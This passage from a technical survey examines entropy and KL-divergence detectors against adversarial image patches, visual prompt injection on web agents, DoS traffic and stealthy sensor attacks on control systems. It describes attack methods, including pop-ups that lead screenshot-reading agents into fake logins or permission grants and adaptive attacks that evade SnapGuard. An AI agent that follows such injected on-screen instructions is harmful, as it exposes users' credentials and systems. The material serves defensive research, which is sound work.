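PAD weights both maps equally, keeps roughly the highest fifth of the combined values and removes small isolated spots. A general-purpose segmentation model divides the image into regions, and PAD blacks out any region at least half covered by the remaining areas.

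### Natural-looking patches

Some attackers use image generators to make patches that resemble ordinary pictures. Jing and colleagues tested Jedi and PAD on these patches, noise patches and patches designed for printing, all pasted digitally into INRIA photographs. The table averages their results for one detector, Faster R-CNN, whose average precision on clean images was 96%. In the table, a patch counts as located if the defence covers at least half of it.

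| Patch type | Located by Jedi | Located by PAD | Precision, no defence | Precision, Jedi | Precision, PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 25% | 100% | 28% | 94% | 96% |
| Printable | 32% | 79% | 56% | 63% | 87% |
| Natural-looking | 33% | 66% | 65% | 68% | 84% |

Jedi barely did better than no defence against natural-looking patches, but it restored almost all of the detector's precision against noise patches, even though it located only a quarter of them. Covering a small part of a noise patch may be enough to disable it. Processing the image may also weaken the attack by itself. Jing and colleagues suggest this happened with another set of photographs, where Jedi failed to locate the patches but resizing made them less effective.

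PAD's developers tuned Jedi for some of the patches because its default settings worked less well. Poor settings therefore probably don't explain the whole gap. INRIA was the hardest dataset in Jedi's original tests. On another detector, the mutual-information map alone averaged 79% precision over five patches, compared with 68% for Jedi. This doesn't isolate the benefit of mutual information, because PAD also used the segmentation model.

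The recompression measure works better on digitally pasted patches than on printed ones, because a camera that photographs a printed patch compresses the patch and the scene in the same way. Jing and colleagues found that mutual information mattered more than recompression for physical patches. PAD still reduced the success rate of printed patches to 2.3% on APRICOT, a collection of indoor and outdoor photographs. However, Jing and colleagues' main experiments didn't include an attacker who knew about PAD.

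### Nearly invisible patches

An attacker can also alter a region so slightly that it still looks like the original. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) places patches where the vision model is sensitive and the surrounding texture hides the changes, and it preserves each pixel's basic colour. In a study, 28 people picked out the altered image 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for an earlier type of patch.

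They tested five kinds of patch against Jedi on ImageNet. An attack succeeded if the model still labelled the repaired image as a toaster.

| Patch | Success without defence | Success after Jedi |
|---|---|---|
| Google Patch (conspicuous) | 99.1% | 46.8% |
| LaVAN (conspicuous) | 100.0% | 50.9% |
| GDPA (partly blended) | 93.7% | 67.1% |
| MPGD (small pixel changes) | 97.8% | 68.2% |
| IAP (nearly invisible) | 99.5% | 78.6% |

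IAP was not tuned to evade Jedi, yet more than three-quarters of its attacks still worked against Jedi. This is probably because the altered region keeps roughly the same range of pixel values and lies in a part of the image where high entropy is normal. Unlike the low-entropy patches, these patches became harder to detect with almost no loss of strength.

Dutta and Zhang's attack requires more information, though. They optimized each patch for a particular image with full access to the vision model, while most of Jedi's tests used universal patches that work on many images. Their method suits an attack on an uploaded photograph better than one on a moving car, although printed versions succeeded 70% of the time in a separate test. Dutta and Zhang did not test PAD.

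Even the conspicuous patches succeeded about half the time after Jedi repaired the images. The attacks used patches that covered 14% of the image and were meant to produce a specific wrong label, so their success rates aren't directly comparable with the original recovery rates.

### Foliage, text and other busy texture

Foliage, gravel and crowded streets can have as much entropy as a patch. Jedi is designed to exclude them by discarding scattered areas, but Jing and colleagues found its performance unstable and attributed this to high-entropy backgrounds. Another defence, by Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023), detects regions with many edges and fine details. It achieved an overlap of more than 88% on images with patches, but that figure doesn't measure how often it would wrongly mark something like a hedge in an image without a patch.

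Printed text affects histogram-based and edge-based filters differently. If 10% of a region is black and the rest is white, its histogram entropy is only 0.47 bits, however many letters it contains. Text also has many edges, so an edge-based filter could flag the same region. In a photograph, shadows and blur add intermediate shades that raise the histogram entropy.

Jedi and PAD repair images instead of raising an alarm, so false detections show up as lower accuracy on clean images. On INRIA, either defence changed the average precision on clean images by at most one percentage point with each of three detectors. Painting over some leaves rarely hides a person, but an agent that reads road signs or clicks buttons could lose something it needs if a defence paints over even a small area.

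*SpaNN* (2025) describes a way to use Jedi to detect attacks. The detector compares the model's predictions before and after Jedi repairs the image and reports an attack if they differ. If Jedi mistakes a bush for a patch, the detector raises a false alarm only if painting over the bush changes the prediction.

### The entropy of the classifier's output

Detectors can also measure the vision model's uncertainty about its answer, much as SENTRY and DualSentinel do for language models. *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) includes a simple detector of this kind for models that assign a category to every pixel. It averages the entropy of the model's predictions over the pixels and compares the average with a threshold.

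Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*, instead cover part of an image with a dark square and run a classifier on what remains. They repeat this with the square in different positions and average the entropy of the classifier's outputs. The result is the sliding-mask confidence entropy:

H = (1/n) Σᵢ ( −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ )

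Here n is the number of positions and pᵢⱼ is the probability of class j when the square is in position i. The reasoning is that an altered image is often close to the boundary between two classes, so hiding a small area makes the classifier uncertain. The default threshold is 0.1 bits.

Suppose there are two classes and four positions. If the classifier assigns 99% to one class at every position, the mean entropy is 0.08 bits and the image passes. If it splits evenly between the classes at one position instead, the mean rises to 0.31 bits and the filter flags the image.

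The score's formula measures average uncertainty, although Li and colleagues present the score as a measure of how much confidence fluctuates. If a classifier gives a blurred photograph the same 60–40 split at every position, its confidence doesn't fluctuate, yet the score is 0.97 bits. The score can also miss a patch. If covering the patch changes the answer from 99% "toaster" to 99% "stop sign", the entropy stays low, although the changed answer would be strong evidence of manipulation. The alarm based on Jedi would detect this change because it compares the predictions themselves.

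The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, with 1,800 clean images and 200 altered images from each of nine attacks. None of the attacks pasted in a patch. Detection accuracy was above 62% in most cases and reached 96.5% at best. If the test sets had equal numbers of clean and altered images, guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Images altered by four of the attacks, including the widely used projected gradient descent (PGD), had scores close to those of clean images. Li and colleagues explain that some attacks add convincing features of the wrong class, which keeps the classifier confident even when part of the image is hidden.

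### Pop-ups in screenshots

Agents that work from screenshots also face visual prompt injection, in which an attacker puts readable instructions on the visible page. The agent reads them correctly and follows them, so the attack doesn't need a patch that distorts how it processes the image. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested this with ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a session expiry notice. Each had one button, which led to a fake login page, a permission request or a file download. The button's link address was in the page's code but not visible in the screenshot.

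Local entropy would not single out such a pop-up. If the pixels in a window over it are 85% white background, 10% dark text and 5% blue button, the window's entropy is about 0.75 bits. Product photographs on the same page would have much higher entropy, so a defence such as Jedi would be more likely to paint over those. Flagging low entropy instead would catch the pop-up, but also blank margins, search boxes and genuine cookie notices.

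None of the 11 defences in the benchmark measures entropy. The closest is SnapGuard (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which measures how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel and computes the variance of these changes over the whole screenshot. Unlike Jedi, it treats low values as suspicious, on the theory that injected content makes a page unusually smooth. SnapGuard also extracts the text and searches it for phrases such as requests for a password.

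In its designers' tests, SnapGuard detected 66% of attacks on average, with a false-positive rate of 4% on images with embedded text and 14% on screenshots. Without the variance check, the detection rate was 49%. One of the eight attacks used pixel changes too small for people to notice, and SnapGuard detected it 53% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues tested SnapGuard on two agents, one that saw only screenshots and one that also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. An attack succeeded if, before any alarm, the agent requested the file, typed into the fake login page or granted the permission. The adaptive attacker knew how the defence worked and could revise each page up to ten times.

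| Agent | No defence | SnapGuard, static | SnapGuard, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots only | 92.0% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| Screenshots and page elements | 89.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |

Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms in the static test came from the variance check. For the second agent, uniform borders in the screenshots had pushed most pages below the threshold, so the check was responding to the page layout and not to the deception. The variance also depends on the whole screenshot, so an attacker could change it by altering the background without making the pop-up less convincing.

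The benchmark excludes pixel-level attacks, so it doesn't show whether an entropy filter could find an adversarial patch in a screenshot. Zhang and colleagues retrained another detector, WARD, on their attack pages, which use readable pop-ups. The attacks' success rate dropped to zero for both agents, but the retrained detector also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups with the same design for the first agent and 77% for the second.

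## Sensor readings and network traffic

An agent that runs a heating system, balances a robot or guards a network acts mostly on numbers. Numbers have an advantage over text and photographs for filtering, because an engineer can record a thermometer's readings for a week and write down a probability distribution for normal readings. The engineer can then use that distribution to prove how well the best possible detector would do.

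### The entropy of network addresses

In a denial-of-service attack, someone floods a server with traffic so that legitimate users can't reach it. Every packet of data carries a source address and a destination address, and a monitor can compute the entropy of each set of addresses over, say, a minute of traffic. When thousands of hijacked machines flood one server, the source addresses become more varied and the destination addresses less varied.

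The table uses invented data. In an ordinary minute, four users each send one packet to a different server. The other rows add a flood aimed at one of the servers.

| Traffic in one minute | Packets | Source entropy (bits) | Destination entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Plus 12 packets from 12 new addresses | 16 | 4.00 | 0.99 |
| Plus 4 packets from one new address | 8 | 2.00 | 1.55 |

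The larger flood changes both entropies substantially. The smaller one doubles the traffic but leaves the source entropy unchanged, because the increase from adding a new address exactly offsets the decrease from that address sending half of all packets.

An attacker can deliberately cause such a cancellation, because the sender of a packet fills in the source address and can forge it. *Deceiving entropy based DoS detection* (Özçelik and Brooks, 2015) demonstrates this with a proof-of-concept attack. The attacker first listens to the network to learn the normal entropy of its traffic, then forges packets to keep the entropy in its expected range during the flood. The attack either escaped detection or degraded the detector's performance to a level that Özçelik and Brooks call unacceptable. The attacker probably has less freedom over destination addresses, because the packets still have to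 reach the target.

Harmless events can also change the entropy. A product launch or a breaking news story brings many new visitors to one server, which raises source entropy and lowers destination entropy just as a distributed flood does.

One remedy is to measure something besides entropy. The detector in *A practical approach to detection of distributed denial-of-service attacks* runs CUSUM on the entropy of packets and separately counts SYN packets, which computers send to open a connection. The combination did better than entropy or packet counts alone. An attacker can hold the entropy steady by forging addresses, but still has to send many packets to do much harm.

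### Equal entropy, different data

Entropy depends only on how often the values occur, not on which values they are. Suppose that a sensor on a valve normally reports "open" 90% of the time and "closed" 10% of the time. After someone tampers with it, it reports "open" 10% of the time and "closed" 90%. Both sources have an entropy of 0.469 bits, so a filter that compares entropies finds no change at all. The KL divergence between them is large:

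0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.9) = 2.54 bits

Entropy filters have the same blind spot with continuous readings. If a thermometer's errors follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, their entropy depends on the width of the bell curve, not its centre. Adding ten degrees to every reading therefore leaves the entropy unchanged.

A general theorem, the data-processing inequality, explains why a summary can lose evidence but never add any. Let N be the distribution of normal data and A the distribution under attack. If a program computes some summary f of the data, then

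D(f(A)‖f(N)) ≤ D(A‖N)

How much is lost depends on the summary used. For the valve, the average number of "open" reports easily separates the two sources. If successive reports are independent, the share of neighbouring reports that differ is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% for both sources, so it can't distinguish them.

The inequality applies when both distributions are known. A practical filter usually has to estimate them from samples, in which case a summary such as entropy can work better. A monitor needs much less traffic to estimate the entropy of a distribution over a million addresses than to estimate the normal frequency of each address.

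Some transformations of sensor readings lose no information. Many control systems use a Kalman filter, a program that predicts each reading from a model of the machine and the earlier readings. The difference between the actual and predicted readings is called the residual. *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (Weerakkody, Sinopoli and colleagues, 2016) proves that the residuals have the same KL divergence as the original readings, because each sequence can be reconstructed from the other. In a linear system with Gaussian noise, the scaled residuals are also much easier to work with, because in normal operation they are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

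### How many readings a detector needs

For a known attack, the best detector compares the probability of the whole record under attack with its probability in normal operation and raises an alarm if the ratio is high enough. This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The Chernoff–Stein lemma describes how quickly that detector improves as it collects more readings. If the false-positive rate stays below a fixed limit and the readings are independent, the share of attacks it misses after n readings is roughly

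miss rate ≈ e^(−n · D(N‖A))

with D in nats per reading. No other detector can improve on this rate, however sophisticated it is. If the operator fixes the miss rate instead, the false-positive rate falls at a speed set by D(A‖N), which is the version that Weerakkody and colleagues use.

For Gaussian readings whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, the divergence is the same in both directions:

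D = δ² / 2

A shift of 0.1 standard deviations therefore gives 0.005 nats per reading. A miss rate of 1% requires n · D to reach ln 100, or about 4.6, which takes about 920 readings. A shift of one standard deviation gives 0.5 nats per reading and takes about nine readings. The divergence is proportional to the square of the shift, so if an attacker makes the shift ten times smaller, the detector needs a hundred times as many readings.

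These numbers are asymptotic approximations that describe the trend for very long records. They ignore the false-positive rate, which matters a great deal for short records. For Gaussian readings, exact numbers are easy to calculate. The total of n readings follows one of two bell curves, whose centres are δ√n standard deviations apart. To miss 1% of attacks with 1% false positives, the centres must be 4.65 standard deviations apart.

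| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Nats per reading | Readings for 1% misses, by the lemma | Exact, 1% false positives | Exact, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 921 | 2,165 | 2,934 |
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 102 | 241 | 326 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9 | 22 | 30 |

A detector that misses 1% of attacks with a 0.1 shift would still flag 24% of normal records after 921 readings. At one reading a minute, the wait estimated from the lemma is about 15 hours, but lowering false positives to 1% would take 36 hours.

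Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025) raise this problem more generally in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*. The lemma's error grows only as the square root of the record's length, so it becomes unimportant only in long records. Patil and colleagues warn that KL divergence may not be an appropriate measure of stealth in short records, and say that better measures are critical where an alarm must come quickly.

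Other inequalities hold for records of any length. If D is the total divergence over the whole record, then for every detector

false-positive rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − √(D/2)

Four readings with a shift of 0.1 have a total divergence of 0.02 nats, so a detector's false positive and false negative rates add up to at least 0.9. A detector with 1% false positives can catch at most 11% of such attacks from these four readings, and it may catch fewer.

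### The harm a stealthy attack can do

Whether a small shift in a reading is harmless depends on the machine that acts on the reading. Control engineers have studied how much damage an attacker can do while staying hard to detect.

Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector, at any time, has a detection rate more than ε above its false-positive rate. With ε = 0.1, a detector with 1% false positives would catch at most 11% of attacks. They show that an attack meets this condition if the total divergence over the whole record satisfies

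D(A‖N) ≤ ln( 1 / (1 − ε²) )

For ε = 0.1, the limit is about 0.01 nats. A constant shift of 0.1 standard deviations uses this up in two readings.

Khazraei and Pajic (2022) point out in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* that earlier work used the same name for a weaker condition. It required only that the long-run average divergence per reading stay below ε. A permanent shift of 0.1 standard deviations would then count as stealthy for ε = 0.005, even though a good detector would almost always catch it after a few thousand readings. The stricter definition requires the total divergence to stay below the limit forever, so the attack's traces in the readings have to fade.

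Khazraei and Pajic prove that this restriction hardly limits the attacker on some machines that are unstable on their own but that a controller keeps steady. An attacker who controls the sensors of such a machine can cause an arbitrarily large deviation with an arbitrarily small ε. The standard example is a pole balanced upright, and some aircraft are deliberately built to be unstable because it makes them easier to manoeuvre.

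The proof compares three versions of the machine's motion: what it would have done without an attack, what it actually does, and what the false readings describe. In the false readings, the machine starts slightly off course and the controller brings it back. Because the controller works well, this fictitious motion soon becomes almost identical to the motion without an attack. The real machine gets corrections meant for the fictitious one, and its instability makes the initial difference grow.

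Simple numbers show how both can happen together. Suppose that the first residual is off by 0.1 standard deviations and that each later one is off by half as much as the one before. The total divergence is

0.005 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 0.0067 nats

By the bound above, no detector's detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by more than about 8 percentage points, however long it runs. If the real machine's deviation grows by 10% at every step, it is almost 14,000 times its original size after 100 steps. An attacker can make detection even harder by starting with a smaller difference, which only delays the harm.

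Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic find that a better controller, one that quickly returns the machine to its normal state, makes their conditions for a stealthy attack easier to meet, because the misleading traces fade sooner. The more unstable the machine is without its controller, the less time the attacker needs.

Khazraei and Pajic illustrated the theorem with a simulated pendulum whose safe range was within 60 degrees of upright. After the attack began, the pendulum left this range and fell over, while the size of the residuals had the same distribution as before. The simulation used one common detector, which sums the squared residuals, but the proof implies that no other detector would have done much better.

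The theorem assumes the attacker knows the machine's dynamics and, unless these are linear, its actual state during the attack. The basic version also assumes the attacker can alter every sensor. In a linear system, the attacker needs to alter only the sensors that register the unstable motion, but a single trustworthy sensor among them would expose the discrepancy. The attack also depends on natural noise to conceal it. If the machine and its sensors had no noise, even the smallest false reading could in theory reveal the attack.

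Khazraei and Pajic state that if an attacker can alter any of a linear system's sensors, unlimited stealthy harm is possible only when the system is unstable on its own. A room that cools to the outside temperature when its heating fails is stable, so the stealthy harm is limited, although an attacker can still make the room uncomfortable.

Attackers can also hide information instead of sending a false message. *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ye, Esnaola and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who add random noise to measurements so that the operator learns less from the readings about the actual state of the system. Each attacker alters one measurement and doesn't communicate with the others. They all aim to minimize the mutual information between the system's state and the readings while limiting the KL divergence from normal readings. Ye and colleagues prove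 that there is a single equilibrium, in which no attacker can do better by changing strategy alone, and evaluate the attacks on standard models of power grids.

Noise can be cheaper than bias in terms of divergence. If an attacker adds noise that raises a reading's variance by 10%, the divergence is

½ · (0.1 − ln 1.1) ≈ 0.0023 nats

This is less than half the figure for a constant shift of 0.1 standard deviations, although the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. The noise also leaves the average reading unchanged, so a detector that checks only averages would miss the noise. Patil and colleagues show that in a perfectly continuous recording, a test can detect any change in the size of the noise with certainty, so noise loses this advantage there. Real sensors take separate readings, so the continuous case is an idealization.

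### When the sensor is a camera

Many robots and vehicles steer by camera. The image attacks in the previous section cause errors in a vision model. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic instead consider an attacker who supplies an image that the model processes correctly but that shows the wrong situation. For a lane-keeping car, this could be a normal view of the road shifted slightly to one side. An entropy filter that searches for unusual regions, such as Jedi, would have none to detect in such a realistic image.

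The proof for ordinary sensors also applies to cameras because the controller uses the image to work out where the machine is. A neural network may turn the image into a position first, or directly into a steering command. The attacker needs to know how the machine moves and what the camera would show from a slightly different position, but doesn't need to know anything about the network.

An attacker with an accurate running estimate of the machine's state can come arbitrarily close to perfect stealth. If the attacker knows only the equations of motion, larger deviations are easier to detect on nonlinear machines. On linear machines this trade-off disappears, and both attackers can be equally stealthy.

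The simulation again used a pendulum, but with a network trained on 500 pictures to estimate its angle. The attacker altered the images and changed the angular velocity readings to match, starting from an offset of only 0.001 in each. The pendulum left its upright position at either level of attacker knowledge. The residuals grew when the attacker's estimate of the state was less accurate, as the theory predicts, but with an error limit of 0.05 they still looked like those of an unattacked pendulum.

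Replacing a live video feed is harder than sticking a patch on a sign. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic expect that the attacker would have to tamper with the camera's software or intercept its connection to the controller. Their results show only that suitable images exist, not how an attacker could produce convincing ones fast enough in a complicated scene. A network that estimates positions poorly would weaken the guarantee of stealth, but a machine that relied on that network would also steer worse even without an attack.

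### Detecting an injected bias

The proofs don't rule out a useful defence, because most machines are less exposed than a balanced pole and most attackers know less than the proofs assume. A detector can also work better if its designer accounts for stealthy attacks from the start. Dong and Teixeira (2026) do this in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* for attackers who add a constant error to some sensors' readings.

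Dong and Teixeira begin with a weakness of the Kalman filter. When a bias first appears, the residual jumps, and they prove that no other filter of the same type makes the least detectable attack easier to detect at that moment. But the Kalman filter then adjusts its estimate to the false readings, so its predictions move toward the bias and the residual shrinks, making the attack harder to detect.

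The designer of a filter can choose its gain, a set of numbers that determines how strongly the filter adjusts. For each possible gain, Dong and Teixeira find the attacker's best option, which is the bias that does a given amount of harm with the smallest KL divergence. They then select the gain that makes this smallest divergence as large as possible. They can do this calculation for the first reading after the attack begins or for the long run.

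Dong and Teixeira tested the method on a simulated heating system with six rooms and five temperature sensors. The attacker introduced a bias gradually, and the target was the one hardest to detect with the long-run version of the new detector. The table gives the false-positive rate per reading and the average delay before an alarm. To represent an imperfect model of the building, the researchers also altered the model's numbers by up to 20%.

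| Error in the model | Kalman filter | New detector, first reading | New detector, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5%, 43.7 readings | 0.5%, 29.2 readings | 0.5%, 25.0 readings |
| 10% | 0.5%, 43.3 readings | 0.6%, 28.8 readings | 0.7%, 24.3 readings |
| 15% | 0.6%, 42.2 readings | 0.9%, 28.1 readings | 1.3%, 23.8 readings |
| 20% | 4.0%, 39.0 readings | 6.0%, 25.4 readings | 8.0%, 20.9 readings |

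With a correct model, the long-run detector raised the alarm 43% sooner than the Kalman filter at the same false-positive rate of 0.5% per reading. Even that rate is demanding for an operator, since it means a false alarm every 200 readings on average. At a model error of 20%, the long-run detector gives a false alarm every 12 or 13 readings. Its shorter delay at that error is not an improvement, because a detector that raises more false alarms also tends to go off sooner after an attack.

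The new detector's greater sensitivity also makes it react more to mistakes in the model. An operator could recalibrate the threshold on recent normal readings, which would reduce the false alarms but probably lengthen the delay. The tests used simulated Gaussian noise, and the noise in a real building may be less regular.

These results are consistent with the theorem about unstable machines because the simulated rooms return to their normal temperatures on their own. The attacker therefore can't turn a tiny initial error into an unlimited one. The bias has to persist to do harm, which gives a well-designed detector something to measure.

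### Probing the system

A defender can also act on the machine and check whether the readings respond. This helps against a replay attack, in which someone records normal readings and later plays them back to the controller. The recorded readings are genuine, so their entropy and average are normal.

Weerakkody and colleagues prove that, for a common kind of controller, the average divergence of a replay attack falls to zero over time if the effect of the system's starting state fades quickly. They propose a physical watermark, a small random signal that the controller adds to its commands and records. The detector checks whether the sensor readings show the machine's response to the current signal, since a recording contains the response to an old one.

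With the watermark, the average divergence has a lower bound proportional to the variance of the added signal. If the signal's effect on a single sensor has half the standard deviation of the normal residual, this bound is 0.5²/2 = 0.125 nats per reading. By the Chernoff–Stein estimate, a detector with a fixed miss rate would need about 37 readings to reach a 1% false-positive rate.

The watermark makes the machine run less smoothly. Weerakkody and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each 200 steps long, of a vehicle moving along a line. The watermark caused a 40% increase in a combined measure of the vehicle's deviation from its target and the effort of steering it. The divergence fell toward zero without the watermark and stayed above the predicted limit with it. Both the increase and the limit are proportional to the watermark's variance, so an operator who accepts an increase of only 20%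 needs about twice as many readings.

The attackers in the experiment replayed old readings without adjusting them for the watermark. An attacker who could read the controller's commands and knew how the machine responds could compute the missing response and add it to the false readings. The watermark therefore works only while it stays secret.

Patil and colleagues instead design the controller to limit the damage. They model this as a game in which an attacker disturbs the machine to raise its operating cost, but incurs a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. The controller chooses commands that keep the operating cost low under the worst such attack. In simulations of a robot finding its way and of a car's cruise control, the attacker could covertly push the system into unsafe conditions, and the controller could adapt to counter the worst attack. The method doesn't require an explicit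 model of the machine, but the controller must be able to run many simulations of the machine during operation.

### Why the proofs don't carry over to text

These results depend on knowing the distribution of normal data. Sensor noise is often close to a bell curve, and an engineer can measure its width. Nobody knows the true distribution of benign emails or web pages. A language model only approximates it, and the model's errors can be much larger than the signal a filter has to detect. If a model predicts invoices 0.3 nats per token worse than newsletters, the difference is 60 times the 0.005 nats in the sensor example. Collecting more tokens doesn't help, because the error accumulates along with the evidence. In Dong and Teixeira's simulation, a 20% error in a small model of six rooms multiplied false alarms by up to 16.

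For the same reason, nobody can calculate an ε for an email. Without knowing the distribution, neither the defender nor the attacker can check whether a message meets the condition. Low perplexity under one language model doesn't show that it does, since another model or statistic may distinguish the message from ordinary mail.

The Chernoff–Stein lemma also requires a long record with consistent statistics. Some versions allow readings to depend on one another, provided that a long record shows the full range of normal behaviour. An inbox mixes sources, so one long email from a lawyer shows little about how software developers write. A hostile passage may also be only 20 tokens long and need to work only once, but an attack on a heating system usually has to continue for many readings, and each reading gives the detector another chance to catch it.

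DualSentinel probes language models in a way that loosely resembles watermarking. It reruns a prompt with a changed task and checks whether the output responds as it should. But no formula predicts how much a harmless answer should change, so researchers have to estimate DualSentinel's detection rate by experiment.

Harm and statistical distance are related differently in text than in sensor readings. A small false reading does little damage to a machine at first, and the damage grows over time or with the size of the error. A single changed digit in an emailed account number can send a whole payment to a stranger. If every account number is equally likely given the filter's information, the divergence is exactly zero, and no filter that uses only the email can do better than chance. A program that compares the number with the one on file would catch the change.
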